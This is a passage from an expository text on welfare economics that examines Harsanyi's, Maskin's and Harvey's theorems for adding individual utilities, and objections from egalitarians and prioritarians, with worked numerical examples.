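The economist Prasanta Pattanaik raised a related objection in 1968. An observer who satisfies the vNM axioms must have some attitude to risk. That attitude is a matter of taste, so different observers will arrive at different rules. The objection is especially serious for a decision maker with ratings, because there are no facts about how the users see gambles that could settle which observer is right.

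The assumption of equal chances can also be disputed. Harsanyi relied on Laplace's principle that we should give possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to think one likelier than another. John Rawls imagined a similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance", but denied that people there should use probabilities, and concluded that they would make the worst-off position as good as possible. If the utilities in (1, 12) and (4, 6) are the observer's own, Harsanyi's observer prefers the first, with an average of 6.5 against 5, and Rawls's people prefer the second. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports that critics have asked how anyone could know that all free and rational people would accept either rule.

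We could treat the equal chances as an ethical commitment to count everyone equally. Mongin and Pivato think this would defeat the purpose of the argument, which was to derive as much as possible from ignorance and as little as possible from ethical assumptions. If we instead let observers form their own probabilities of being each person, the weights will usually be unequal and differ between observers. Someone who sets aside their income can still judge how to distribute income, but it is harder to say who the observer is once they have also set aside all their preferences.

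Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, accept the impartial observer but question how Harsanyi combines two kinds of lottery. "Accidents of birth" are the imaginary chances of being one person or another. "Life chances" are the real risks that people face once they exist. Suppose that Ada and Ben both want something that only one of them can have, and that the observer thinks it would be equally good for either. The observer has an even chance of being the person who gets it, whether it simply goes to Ada or a coin toss decides. Harsanyi's observer is therefore indifferent between the two, and Diamond objected to this indifference on grounds of fairness. Harsanyi replied that a coin toss adds nothing, because the lottery of birth has already given everyone an equal chance.

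Harsanyi's observer also doesn't care who faces a risk. Suppose Ada is comfortable with gambles and Ben hates them, but the possible results of a coin toss are equally good for both. Harsanyi's axioms rule out the observer preferring to face the toss as Ada. That is odd, since the principle of acceptance was supposed to make the observer adopt each person's own view of the risks they face.

Grant and colleagues therefore apply the independence axiom to each kind of lottery separately. Each user satisfies it for life chances, and the observer satisfies it for accidents of birth. They keep the principle of acceptance, and they consider only lotteries about which the users' interests conflict, so that whenever one user prefers a lottery to another, somebody else prefers the reverse. With equal chances of being each person, the observer then ranks certain outcomes by

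φ₁(u₁(O)) + φ₂(u₂(O)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(O)),

where uᵢ is user i's vNM utility and each φᵢ is some increasing function. These functions are concave exactly when the observer, other things equal, would rather have people face real chances in life than have birth settle everything. They are straight lines, which gives Harsanyi's sum, exactly when the observer is indifferent between the two kinds of chance.

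If every outcome is certain, nobody faces life chances, but Harsanyi still needs the observer to have this indifference. Without it, the argument leaves open whether to add vNM utilities, their square roots or some other increasing function of them, even if we accept the equal chances and the comparisons between people.

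## Which conditions on certain outcomes alone lead to a sum?

Harsanyi had another argument for adding utilities, which doesn't involve chance. It relies on separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to how we should rank its options. For example, if Cleo is equally well off in two outcomes, then how well off she is can't affect which of them is better.

The economist Marcus Fleming was the first to prove that separability leads to a sum, in *A Cardinal Concept of Welfare* (1952). Harsanyi endorsed the argument in 1955, in the article that contains his theorem about lotteries, and developed it in a 1977 book. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he saw it as an advantage that the argument involves no uncertainty. He also thought that critics had to defeat this argument, the aggregation theorem and the impartial observer argument to refute his case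 for utilitarianism. The economists Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman later worked out the general mathematics.

The theorem has these conditions:

- The decision maker ranks all outcomes completely and transitively, and the ranking satisfies outcome Pareto.
- The ranking is separable, whichever group of people is unaffected.
- The ranking is continuous, so if every outcome in a sequence is at least as good as some outcome O, the outcome that the sequence approaches is also at least as good as O.
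- Each person's utility can vary smoothly, whatever utilities the other people have.
- There are at least three people.

The decision maker then ranks outcomes by

g₁(u₁) + g₂(u₂) + … + gₙ(uₙ),

where each g is an increasing function. If the decision maker is also impartial, so that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference, the same function g works for everyone.

### Measuring one person's gains by another's

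Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example of dividing fruit among three people. The same steps work with ratings. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo rate outcomes from 0 upwards, and we can see how a decision maker ranks outcomes for them but not why. We want to find out what the decision maker is adding up.

1. We choose a measuring rod, which is raising Ada's rating from 0 to 1.

2. We look for the rating that Ben would need for his gain to be as good as Ada's. Suppose the decision maker is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), where Ada's rating comes first. Ben's first step therefore runs from 0 to 1.

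3. Now we start with Ben at 1 and use the same rod again. Suppose the decision maker is indifferent between (1, 1) and (0, 4), and then between (1, 4) and (0, 9). Ben's second step runs from 1 to 4 and his third from 4 to 9, and each is worth as much as Ada's first point.

4. We measure Cleo's ratings in the same way. To measure Ada's ratings above 1, we use Ben's first step as the rod. Suppose that everyone's steps end at 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

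Separability allows us to ignore anyone not involved in a comparison, as we have done so far. Without it, Ben's second step might end at 4 when Cleo is badly off and at 5 when she is well off.

5. Finally, we trade steps between Ben and Cleo, with Ada as a go-between. Suppose the three ratings are (0, 9, 4). Taking one step from Ben and giving Ada her first point leads to (1, 4, 4), which is equally good. Taking that point back from Ada and giving Cleo a step leads to (0, 4, 9), which is equally good again. If we keep going until Ben has nothing, Cleo has five steps, or a rating of 25.

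We can convert any outcome in this way into an equally good one where only one person has anything. By outcome Pareto, the more steps that person has, the better. The decision maker therefore ranks outcomes by their total number of steps. (For ratings that fall between steps, we start again with a shorter rod.)

In this example, a rating of 9 is three steps and a rating of 25 is five, so the decision maker has been adding the square roots of the ratings. If the steps had ended at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the decision maker would have been adding the ratings themselves. The proof works in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer adding ratings to adding their square roots, or the reverse.

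### Why two people aren't enough

If there are only two people and a choice leaves one of them unaffected, only the other person's utility changes. Outcome Pareto already implies that more utility for that person is better, however much the unaffected person has, so separability adds nothing.

The decision maker from the earlier example averages Ada's and Ben's utilities and subtracts an eighth of the gap between them. This gives the same ranking as multiplying the lower utility by 5 and the higher one by 3, then adding.

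| One outcome | Score | Another outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 24 | (3, 3) | 24 |
| (3, 6) | 33 | (11, 0) | 33 |
| (8, 6) | 54 | (11, 3) | 48 |

Suppose this decision maker were adding some function g of Ada's utility to some function h of Ben's. The two ties would require

g(8) + h(0) = g(3) + h(3) and g(3) + h(6) = g(11) + h(0).

If we add these equations and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, we get g(8) + h(6) = g(11) + h(3). But (8, 6) scores higher than (11, 3), so no such functions exist.

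To get a sum for two people, we have to require that whenever two ties match up like this, the third pair of outcomes ties too. Mathematicians call this the Thomsen condition. It is harder to defend than separability because it doesn't express any obvious moral idea. A more natural approach is to require that the ranking for two people be part of a separable ranking for three.

### Which function of utility to add

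Separability excludes rules that score each person's utility according to its rank, and rules that subtract something for gaps between people's utilities. But it allows both a prioritarian rule and a rule that adds the squares of utilities, which favours people who are already well off. If all utilities are positive, even the product rule qualifies, since it amounts to adding logarithms. Leximin satisfies separability too, but the theorem excludes it because it isn't continuous.

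The sum of g(uᵢ) need not rank outcomes in the same way as the sum of the original utilities uᵢ. Two impartial decision makers who accept separability can use different functions g and so rank some outcomes differently. If we define each person's "utility" as g(uᵢ), we can still say that the decision maker adds utilities, and Harsanyi regarded the result as a kind of utilitarianism. *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, 1980) reports a good deal of confusion on this point in the literature.

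The function g comes from the decision maker's own trade-offs between people, which limits how much the theorem can help someone who hasn't yet decided how to make them. If a hospital already ranks every way of treating three patients, and its ranking meets the conditions, we can work out what it is adding. A hospital that has only the patients' ratings and wants to know how to combine them learns only that it should add some increasing function of each rating.

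In Harsanyi's theorem, the users' attitudes to risk determine whether g is a straight line. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that a theorem without probabilities can't use risk neutrality to show that it is. Some versions add conditions that narrow the choice of g, but one that Pitis cites still leaves a whole family of functions based on powers of utility. Ng (2000), in *From separability to unweighted sum*, argues that, given separability, an axiom expressing a kind of individualism leads to the plain sum.

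### Should unaffected people matter?

Fleming defended separability by pointing out how little we know about people we can't affect, such as any present-day Martians or people in the far future. If their welfare could change which of our options is better, we could hardly ever know what to do. Harsanyi saw separability as an extension of the Pareto principle. When a choice affects two people, the Pareto principle lets their interests settle it if they agree, and separability lets their interests settle it even if they disagree.

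Egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, have a reason to reject separability. The inequality of an outcome depends on everybody's utility, including that of people the choice doesn't affect. Suppose an egalitarian values an outcome at the total utility minus half the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person. The choice is between utilities of (4, 4) and (3, 6) for Ada and Ben, and Cleo's utility is the same either way.

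| Cleo's utility | Value if Ada and Ben get (4, 4) | Value if Ada and Ben get (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | **12** | 11.5 |
| 20 | 20 | **20.5** |

When Cleo has 4, the first option makes everyone equal, and this egalitarian thinks that equality matters more than one extra unit of utility. When Cleo has 20, there is a large inequality whichever option is chosen, and the egalitarian thinks that making it slightly larger matters less than the extra unit. This view seems coherent, and it never violates outcome Pareto.

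A defender of separability can reply that inequality often affects people who seem unaffected. Fleming and Harsanyi stressed that if people care about their relative income, a change in someone else's income can make them better or worse off. If Cleo resents being poorer than Ben, her utility should already include that, so separability doesn't apply to the choice. This reply accounts for the harm inequality does to people, but it doesn't answer egalitarians who think inequality would be bad even if nobody minded it.

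Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Fleming (1957) with a further argument, which derives separability from lottery Pareto and a dominance principle. We can see how this kind of argument works by offering the egalitarian two gambles on a fair coin, whose outcomes are utilities for Ada, Ben and Cleo.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | (4, 4, 4) | (3, 6, 20) |
| Second gamble | (3, 6, 4) | (4, 4, 20) |

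The egalitarian prefers the result of the first gamble whichever way the coin lands, so by statewise dominance the first gamble is better. But both gambles give Ada an even chance of 4 or 3, Ben an even chance of 4 or 6, and Cleo an even chance of 4 or 20. All three are indifferent, so lottery Pareto requires the decision maker to be indifferent too. The same conflict arises for anyone whose ranking of two options reverses when an unaffected person's utility changes.

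The egalitarian therefore has to give up lottery Pareto or dominance. Lottery Pareto seems easier to give up, since an egalitarian can say that each person's chances don't show how equal the results will be. In any case, this argument relies on gambles, so it can't help someone who turned to separability to avoid them.

### Comparing gains but not levels

To show that g is a straight line, we need a premise about what the utility numbers mean. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, supply one. They look for a rule that can rank at least three outcomes whatever utilities the users turn out to have, and they give it four conditions:

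- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the rule ranks two outcomes depends only on the users' utilities in those two outcomes.
- **Outcome Pareto.**
- **Impartiality:** if two users exchange all their utilities, the ranking stays the same.
- **Invariance:** the ranking also stays the same if we add a separate constant to each user's utilities, or multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number.

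Invariance expresses the idea that we can compare people's gains and losses but not how well off they are. In the earlier example of P, Q and R, adding 10 to all of Ada's numbers stopped her looking badly off. If such a change makes no difference, the question of who is worse off has no answer. But in a move from Q to P, Ada still loses 2 and Ben still gains 3.

Only the sum rule meets all four conditions. The proof for two people is short. Suppose we compare (6, 2) with (4, 4), which have the same total.

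1. Subtract 4 from both of Ada's numbers and 2 from both of Ben's. The outcomes become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and by invariance this doesn't affect how they compare.

2. In both of these outcomes, one person has 2 and the other has 0. By impartiality, they are equally good.

3. So (6, 2) and (4, 4) are equally good too.

The same method works for any two outcomes with equal totals, since whatever one person gains the other must lose. If the totals differ, we can use outcome Pareto as well to show that the outcome with the larger total is better. For example, (6, 3) is better than (6, 2), which is as good as (4, 4), so (6, 3) is better than (4, 4).

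The second step uses independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under impartiality, exchanging Ada's and Ben's utilities doesn't change which outcome the rule favours. Impartiality alone would allow a rule that always favours the outcome called X, whether X is (2, 0) or (0, 2). d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if the rule also satisfies independence and outcome Pareto, which outcome it favours depends only on the utilities, not on the outcomes' names.

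For more people, we sort each list of utilities from lowest to highest, subtract the smaller of the two numbers in each position from both lists, and repeat. The table compares (9, 1, 2) with (3, 4, 5), which both total 12.

| | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | (9, 1, 2) | (3, 4, 5) |
| Sort | (1, 2, 9) | (3, 4, 5) |
| Subtract 1, 2 and 5 | (0, 0, 4) | (2, 2, 0) |
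| Sort | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 2, 2) |
| Subtract 0, 0 and 2 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

We can sort the lists because of impartiality and do the subtraction because of invariance. The lists end up identical, so the original outcomes are equally good. The proof doesn't assume separability, because the invariance condition already implies it.

Harsanyi's theorem imposes conditions on lotteries that may never be available, while this one imposes conditions on utilities that perhaps nobody has. To use it, a decision maker choosing among P, Q and R must accept that the same rule should apply even if Ada and Ben had quite different utilities. That is reasonable if we want a general method, such as a voting rule or a piece of software, but somebody making a single decision could refuse to accept it.

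### Changing what we can compare

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) shows that if we drop impartiality and keep the other conditions, there are still fixed, non-negative weights such that an outcome with a higher weighted sum of utilities is always better. But all the weight may go to one person. For example, the decision maker could follow Ada's preferences and consult Ben's only when Ada is indifferent. Continuity excludes this rule by forcing every weight to be positive.

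Allowing each person a separate unit as well as a separate zero point leaves only dictatorship. When the rule compares two outcomes, it can use only two numbers for each person, and changing the zero point and the unit can turn any gain into a gain of 1. A gain of 100 for Ada then looks the same as a gain of 1 for Ben. Only the order of each person's numbers still matters, so Arrow's theorem applies. The theorem about the sum rule assumes a common unit.

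d'Aspremont and Gevers also consider the opposite case, in which we can compare how well off people are but not the size of their gains. The ranking must then stay the same when we apply any increasing function to everyone's utilities, as long as it is the same function for all. Suppose a decision maker prefers (4, 6) to (1, 12). An increasing function could turn 1 into 3 and 12 into 1,000 and leave 4 and 6 alone. So the decision maker must also prefer (4, 6) to (3, 1000). On the other hand, a decision maker who prefers (1, 12) to (4, 6) must also prefer (−1000, 7) to (4, 6).

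If we also require separability, the decision maker must always take the same side in such conflicts. Together with outcome Pareto, impartiality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, this leaves only leximin and its mirror image, which gives absolute priority to the best-off person. d'Aspremont and Gevers exclude the mirror image by a separate condition. The sum rule meets every condition in this argument for leximin, including separability, except the one about comparisons. Someone who accepts the other conditions can therefore reach either the sum or leximin, depending on a single premise about what we can compare.

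### What the invariance condition assumes

Critics of the sum rule object that it ignores how utility is distributed. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that this feature is "of course built in the invariance axiom", but add that the rule can still favour equal incomes if an extra dollar matters less to people who have more. A prioritarian would say that a gain for Ada matters more because she is worse off than Ben. The invariance condition excludes this claim without rebutting it, by assuming that "worse off than Ben" has no meaning, or at least that the decision maker may not use it.

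The condition is reasonable if we can't compare levels. Suppose Ada and Ben each report gains and losses relative to their own current situation, and we have put these reports in a common unit. A zero then means "no change" for both, and we can't tell from the numbers who is worse off to begin with. A decision maker with only these numbers can't give priority to the worse off. This justification for ignoring levels depends on the decision maker's lack of information, so it would disappear if Ada turned out to be much poorer or sicker than Ben.

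Being able to compare gains but not levels is also rather unusual. The economist Eric Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls this "somewhat arbitrary". Mongin's defence is that this is the most demanding of the standard invariance conditions that the sum rule can satisfy, and that the next stronger one leaves only dictatorship. That makes the condition a natural mathematical boundary, but it isn't a moral reason to ignore levels.

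The invariance condition is equivalent to a condition on gambles. Averaging (6, 2) and (4, 4) each with a third list, (0, 10), gives (3, 6) and (2, 7). Halving everyone's utilities in the original two lists and then adding 5 to Ben's gives the same numbers, so invariance requires the averages to rank in the same order as the original lists. If the numbers are vNM utilities and a coin toss produces the averages, this requirement is the independence condition from expected utility theory. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, prove that a ranking of utility lists satisfies one condition exactly when it satisfies the other. They conclude that, in this form, Harsanyi's theorem is ethically neither better nor worse than earlier derivations of the sum rule.

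So the argument from invariance doesn't involve chance, but it places the same mathematical restriction on how the decision maker ranks lists of utilities. The reasons for accepting that restriction are different. Someone who rejects independence because of Allais's example could still accept invariance because each person's zero point is arbitrary, and someone who thinks rationality requires independence may reject invariance because they believe levels of welfare are meaningful.

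### Combining separability with a weaker condition

d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that once we allow comparisons between people, the natural assumption is that we can compare both levels and gains. The ranking must then stay the same only when we add the same constant to everyone's utilities or multiply them all by the same positive number. Many rules satisfy this weaker condition, including leximin and the rule that subtracts half the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person.

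In 1978, Maskin proved that we can still get the sum rule by also assuming separability and continuity. These two conditions, together with outcome Pareto, impartiality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, imply that the decision maker adds up some function g of each person's utility. The common change of scale then forces g to be a straight line.

For example, a decision maker who adds the square roots of people's utilities is indifferent between (100, 0) and (25, 25). Multiplying every utility by 4 gives (400, 0) and (100, 100), which still tie. But adding 11 to each of the original utilities gives (111, 11) and (36, 36), and the decision maker now prefers the first, by 13.85 to 12. So changing the unit of utility doesn't affect how adding square roots ranks outcomes, but moving the zero point can.

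Another prioritarian might add up −2⁻ᵘ across people, where u is each person's utility. They would prefer (1, 1) to (3, 0), because the totals are −1 and −1.125. Adding the same constant to everyone's utilities never changes the ranking. But if we divide all utilities by 10, the outcomes become (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0), with totals of about −1.87 and −1.81, so the preference reverses. The ranking therefore depends on the unit in which we measure utility, though not on the zero point.

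Only a straight line works with both. Here is a version of Maskin's proof. Let m be the number for which (m, m) is as good as (1, 0). Since g can have any zero point and unit, we can set g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The tie then means that g(m) = 1/2, halfway between g(0) and g(1). By changing the common scale, we can show the same for any two utilities, so going a fraction m of the way from the lower to the higher always takes g exactly halfway between its values at the two.

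1. Between 0 and m, this gives g(m²) = 1/4.

2. Between m and 1, it gives g(2m − m²) = 3/4.

3. Between m² and 2m − m², it gives g(3m² − 2m³) = 1/2.

4. But g(m) is also 1/2, and g is increasing, so 3m² − 2m³ = m. Dividing by m and rearranging gives (2m − 1)(m − 1) = 0. Since m is less than 1, it must be 1/2.

The value of g at the midpoint of any two utilities is therefore the average of its values at those utilities. A continuous function with this property is a straight line, so the decision maker ranks outcomes by total utility.

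Maskin's theorem is harder for a prioritarian to dismiss, because it allows the decision maker to know who is worse off. Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off person can reject continuity, since leximin satisfies all the other conditions. But a prioritarian who gives the worse off only some extra weight will usually want to keep continuity. If they also accept separability and impartiality, they have to claim that the zero point or the unit of the utility scale isn't arbitrary.

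That claim isn't far-fetched. Maskin mentions Sen's suggestion that there may be a level of utility "below which misery dominates". If so, adding the same constant to everyone's utilities could lift them all out of misery, and we might reasonably rank the options differently afterwards. For example, a decision maker who adds the square roots of people's utilities prefers (36, 36) to (100, 0). If everyone has 1,000 more, they prefer (1100, 1000) to (1036, 1036), because both people are now far from zero.

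Blackorby and colleagues object to the common change of scale for a similar reason. They write that the condition discards morally relevant information if a decision maker knows how well off people are in absolute terms. They quote Sen's remark that deriving moral principles from limits on information may look like "a confusion of ethical and epistemological considerations". They also doubt that the same limits apply to everyone. A decision maker who is one of the users may know their own absolute level of welfare but have to guess at other people's.

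How much force the condition has therefore depends on where the numbers come from. If users rate outcomes from 0 to 10, but the survey's designer could just as well have used a scale from 20 to 40, the choice of scale shouldn't affect the decision, so adding the square roots of the ratings would be a mistake. But a prioritarian can say that the survey failed to measure something that matters, how close each person is to a life of misery, and that the decision maker should try to find this out rather than add the ratings as they are.

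## Can comparisons of preference strength replace lotteries?

The invariance theorems assume that differences in utility are already meaningful. If gambles don't give them that meaning, the obvious candidate is strength of preference. Someone may think, without considering any gambles, that moving from a damp flat to a dry one would matter more than adding a balcony to the dry one.

According to Baccelli and Mongin, Vilfredo Pareto, the economist who did most to make utility ordinal, thought in 1909 that a consumer could tell which of two exchanges of goods was more satisfying, but he considered such judgements too imprecise for science. In 1934 Oskar Lange claimed that these judgements would yield a cardinal scale, but his proof was unsound. Alt gave a correct proof in 1936.

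### Building a scale out of changes

Alt's method starts from a ranking of changes, where the earlier methods started from a ranking of outcomes or lotteries. Suppose Ada is looking for a flat and cares only about its size. We ask her which of two moves would be the greater improvement. Yuhki Hosoya's *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* gives a modern version of Alt's axioms. Ada's ranking of changes must be complete and transitive, and it must meet three further conditions:

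- **Consistency:** Ada likes x at least as much as y exactly when, from any starting point, moving to x is at least as great an improvement as moving to y.
- **Crossover:** if moving from y to x is as great an improvement as moving from w to z, then moving from z to x is as great an improvement as moving from w to y.
- **Continuity:** if a comparison holds all along a sequence of changes, it also holds for the changes that the sequence approaches.

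When outcomes vary continuously, as sizes do, a ranking of changes meets these conditions exactly when there is a continuous function u such that moving from y to x is at least as great an improvement as moving from w to z whenever

u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w),

and not otherwise. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary. Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, found simpler and more general conditions, from which all the earlier derivations follow.

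Here is how we could build Ada's scale.

1. We give a flat of 20 square metres a utility of 0 and one of 30 a utility of 1. This fixes the zero point and the unit.

2. We ask what size would improve on 30 as much as 30 improves on 20. Ada says 45, which therefore gets a utility of 2. The next step takes her to 70, which gets 3.

3. To fill in the gaps, we ask for a size that splits a step into two equal improvements. Between 30 and 45 she chooses 37, which gets 1.5.

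4. We check her answers. Moving from 45 to 70 is as great an improvement as moving from 20 to 30, so by the crossover condition, moving from 30 to 70 must be as great as moving from 20 to 45. If Ada disagrees, no numbers fit what she has told us.

This works because we can always ask about another size. With a short list of outcomes, the answers only narrow down the utilities. The traveller whose utility is 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff might say that moving from Amsterdam to Bangkok is a smaller improvement than moving from Bangkok to Cardiff. Bangkok's utility is then below 0.5, but it could be 0.1 or 0.49.

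That may be enough. If two such travellers share a unit, sending both to Bangkok gives a total utility below 1, so the sum rule ranks it below sending one to Cardiff and the other to Amsterdam. But with three travellers, the sum rule ranks sending everyone to Bangkok above sending one to Cardiff and two to Amsterdam only if Bangkok's utility is above a third. To find out whether it is, we would have to enlarge the list, perhaps by combining each city with different amounts of spending money.

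### Harvey's theorem

Harvey (1999), in *Aggregation of individuals' preference intensities into social preference intensity*, replaces the lotteries in Harsanyi's theorem with changes. In Hosoya's version, the theorem has these conditions:

- Each user ranks changes in a way that a continuous preference-strength utility represents, and so does the decision maker. Their rankings of outcomes match their rankings of changes.
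- Outcomes vary continuously.
- Whatever utility levels we pick for the users, some outcome gives each of them the level we picked. Hosoya calls this semi-separability.
- The decision maker satisfies outcome Pareto.
- **Equal strength:** if two changes are equally strong for every user, they are equally strong overall.

If u₁, …, uₙ are the users' preference-strength utilities and v is the decision maker's, it follows that

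v(O) = a₁u₁(O) + a₂u₂(O) + … + aₙuₙ(O) + b,

where every weight is positive. No probabilities appear in the premises or the conclusion.

The proof for Ada and Ben goes as follows.

1. Any two changes that both raise Ada's utility by 2 and Ben's by 3 are equally strong for each of them, so they are equally strong overall. The size of an overall improvement therefore depends only on how much each person gains. Let F(2, 3) be its size for these gains, measured on the decision maker's scale.

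2. We can make the change in two stages, first raising Ada's utility and then Ben's. Semi-separability guarantees that the intermediate outcome exists. The two stages must add up to the whole change, so F(2, 3) = F(2, 0) + F(0, 3).

3. Ada's gain can also be divided. A gain of 2 is two gains of 1, so F(2, 0) is twice F(1, 0). In the same way, half a unit counts half as much, and so on for ever finer fractions.

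4. By outcome Pareto, a larger gain for Ada always counts for more, so the values between these fractions must lie on the same straight line. Each unit of Ada's utility therefore adds a fixed positive amount a₁, and each unit of Ben's adds a₂.

In Harsanyi's theorem the decision maker averages over the results of a lottery. Here the decision maker adds one change to the next instead.

The theorem depends mainly on the equal-strength condition. Hosoya thinks it is not a strong requirement, but a prioritarian would disagree. Suppose Ada's utility could rise from 0 to 10 or from 90 to 100, and Ben is unaffected. The two changes are equally strong for Ada and make no difference to Ben, so the condition implies that they are equally great improvements overall. A prioritarian denies this, because Ada is much worse off at the start of the first change. So the theorem gives prioritarians little reason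 to change their view, although it shows that anyone who accepts equal strength, along with the other conditions, can't use a curved function.

The decision maker must also compare the sizes of overall improvements. Suppose someone ranks outcomes by adding the square roots of people's utilities, but refuses to say how much better one outcome is than another. They satisfy outcome Pareto, and the equal-strength condition has nothing to apply to. Hosoya concedes that this requirement is stronger than what utilitarian arguments usually assume. But Harsanyi thought of the social ranking as an individual's ethical view, and someone who can compare the strength of their own preferences can perhaps do the same for their ethical judgements.

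Semi-separability is easiest to satisfy when each person cares only about their own goods. Hosoya shows that it can also hold when people affect one another or share public goods, if money payments can compensate for these effects. The decision maker must be able to rank the outcomes, but they needn't be affordable, so Harvey's theorem, like Harsanyi's, can rely on options that nobody will ever be offered.

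With few outcomes, the equal-strength condition may have no effect. Suppose Ada and Ben have preference-strength utilities of (1, 12) in P, (3, 9) in Q and (4, 6) in R. Ada gains 2 and Ben loses 3 in the move from P to Q, and Ada gains 1 and Ben loses 3 in the move from Q to R. No two different changes among these outcomes are equally strong for both users, so the decision maker may still rank Q last.

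Harvey's original condition is stronger. As *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem* (Suzuki 2019) presents it, the condition applies the full Pareto principle to changes. If one change is at least as great an improvement as another for everyone, and greater for someone, it is a greater improvement overall. Moving from P to Q must then be a greater improvement than moving from Q to R, because Ada gains more from the first move and Ben loses the same from each. This puts Q above the average of P and R on the decision maker's scale, so Q can't come last. Seven of the thirteen possible rankings remain, the same seven that were left when we applied lottery Pareto to Q and an even chance of P or R.

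Suzuki objects on technical grounds that the only known axioms both necessary and sufficient for a scale of this kind apply to finite sets of outcomes. Suzuki also objects that Harvey assumes suitable scales exist, without deriving them from axioms on the rankings together with the Pareto condition. Suzuki offers a theorem that derives them, using axioms that are sufficient but not necessary.

An objection like Weymark's can also arise here. We could represent Ada's flats by 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let equal ratios stand for equal improvements. The weighted sum would then become a weighted product that ranks outcomes in the same way.

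Harvey's approach has a clear advantage over Harsanyi's because, as Harvey points out, it doesn't require people to agree about probabilities. The duelling gentlemen's optimistic forecasts cause no trouble, since the Pareto condition covers only changes between outcomes. But Harvey's theorem, like Harsanyi's, doesn't determine the weights, because it uses only comparisons between changes for the same person, not between Ada's changes and Ben's.

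### When both theorems apply

Hosoya proves that if a decision maker accepts both Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries and Harvey's conditions for changes, each user's vNM utility and preference-strength utility must be the same, apart from the zero point and unit. The proof also requires semi-separability, continuity of both kinds of utility, and at least two users who prefer some outcomes to others.

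To see why, suppose Ada's preference-strength utility is the amount of some good she has, and her vNM utility is the square root of that amount. Ben may or may not get a bicycle, which is worth 1 on his vNM scale. By Harsanyi's theorem, the decision maker adds vNM utilities, here with all weights equal to 1. The decision maker is then indifferent between the two outcomes in each row.

| Ada has more, Ben has no bicycle | Ada has less, Ben has the bicycle | Ada's difference in preference strength |
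|---|---|---|
| Ada has 1 | Ada has 0 | 1 |
| Ada has 4 | Ada has 1 | 3 |
| Ada has 9 | Ada has 4 | 5 |

By Harvey's theorem, the decision maker also ranks these outcomes by a weighted sum of preference-strength utilities. For that to hold, the bicycle would have to be worth as much as 1, 3 and 5 units of Ada's utility at once, which is impossible. If one of Ada's two scales were a linear function of the other, these three amounts would be equal.

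This argument requires only that the two formulas rank the same outcomes and that there are enough trade-offs between people to compare the formulas. It doesn't depend on what gambles or strength of preference are. Hosoya remarks that any third kind of utility with its own theorem about sums would have to coincide with the other two. In Hosoya's counterexample, outcomes differ only in a number between 0 and 1, and both users want it to be as large as possible. The scales can differ because the users never disagree, so the decision maker never has to trade one person's utility for the other's.

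Hosoya considers two ways to interpret the theorem. The optimistic one is that we can stop worrying about the distinction and estimate strength of preference from gambles, using well-developed methods. Hosoya favours the pessimistic one, that the result is suspicious. Attitudes to chance and strength of preference seem unrelated, and neither theorem has an axiom that openly connects them, so one of the axioms must be stronger than it looks.

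Hosoya uses elimination to find which assumption makes people's vNM utilities coincide with their preference-strength utilities. The assumptions that both kinds of utility exist can't explain the result, because without them there would be nothing to coincide. The equal strength assumption seems mild. That leaves Pareto indifference for lotteries, which, as reported earlier, makes the decision maker copy each user's attitude to risk. Hosoya presents this as a modern form of Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 warning against treating vNM utility as a measure of preference strength.

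Fleurbaey and Mongin drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their similar theorem about a classical utilitarian. They counted the match between welfare and vNM utility as support for Harsanyi, because it shows that his sum adds up the quantities a utilitarian cares about.

Both interpretations are consistent with the mathematics. If Ada's two scales differ, the decision maker has to give up at least one of the conditions, but it need not be the one Hosoya gives up. Suppose a prioritarian adds the square roots of Ada's and Ben's preference-strength utilities, and finds that these square roots are also their vNM utilities. She can keep all of Harsanyi's conditions and reject equal strength. A utilitarian who wants to add the preference-strength utilities themselves can keep equal strength and reject lottery Pareto. Each has reason to find out first whether people's two scales differ.

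### Do the two scales agree in people?

Fleurbaey and Mongin describe an axiom that would make preference strength agree with preferences between lotteries. A person must like an even chance of x or y at least as much as an even chance of z or w exactly when moving from z to x is at least as great an improvement as moving from y to w. On Ada's scale, a flat of 37 square metres is halfway between one of 20 and one of 70. Under this axiom, she should be indifferent between 37 square metres for sure and a fair coin toss between 20 and 70. If she would accept 33 to avoid the toss, she is more cautious than her strength of preference explains.

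Decision analysts call this her intrinsic risk attitude. In *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference*, which came before Harvey's work, Dyer and Sarin proposed adding up preferences by strength when outcomes are certain. They warned that we generally can't expect any particular relation between a scale built from strength of preference and one built from lotteries, but they showed how to convert one group rule into the other with a little extra information from a group member.

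Smidts (1997), in *The relationship between risk attitude and strength of preference*, measured 253 farmers' utility from lotteries and their strength of preference in two consecutive years, using the risk of price changes. An exponential relation between the two scales fit the data clearly better than a straight line. The farmers' intrinsic risk attitudes differed considerably in direction and degree. Most were intrinsically risk seeking, meaning they were more willing to gamble than their strength of preference would suggest.

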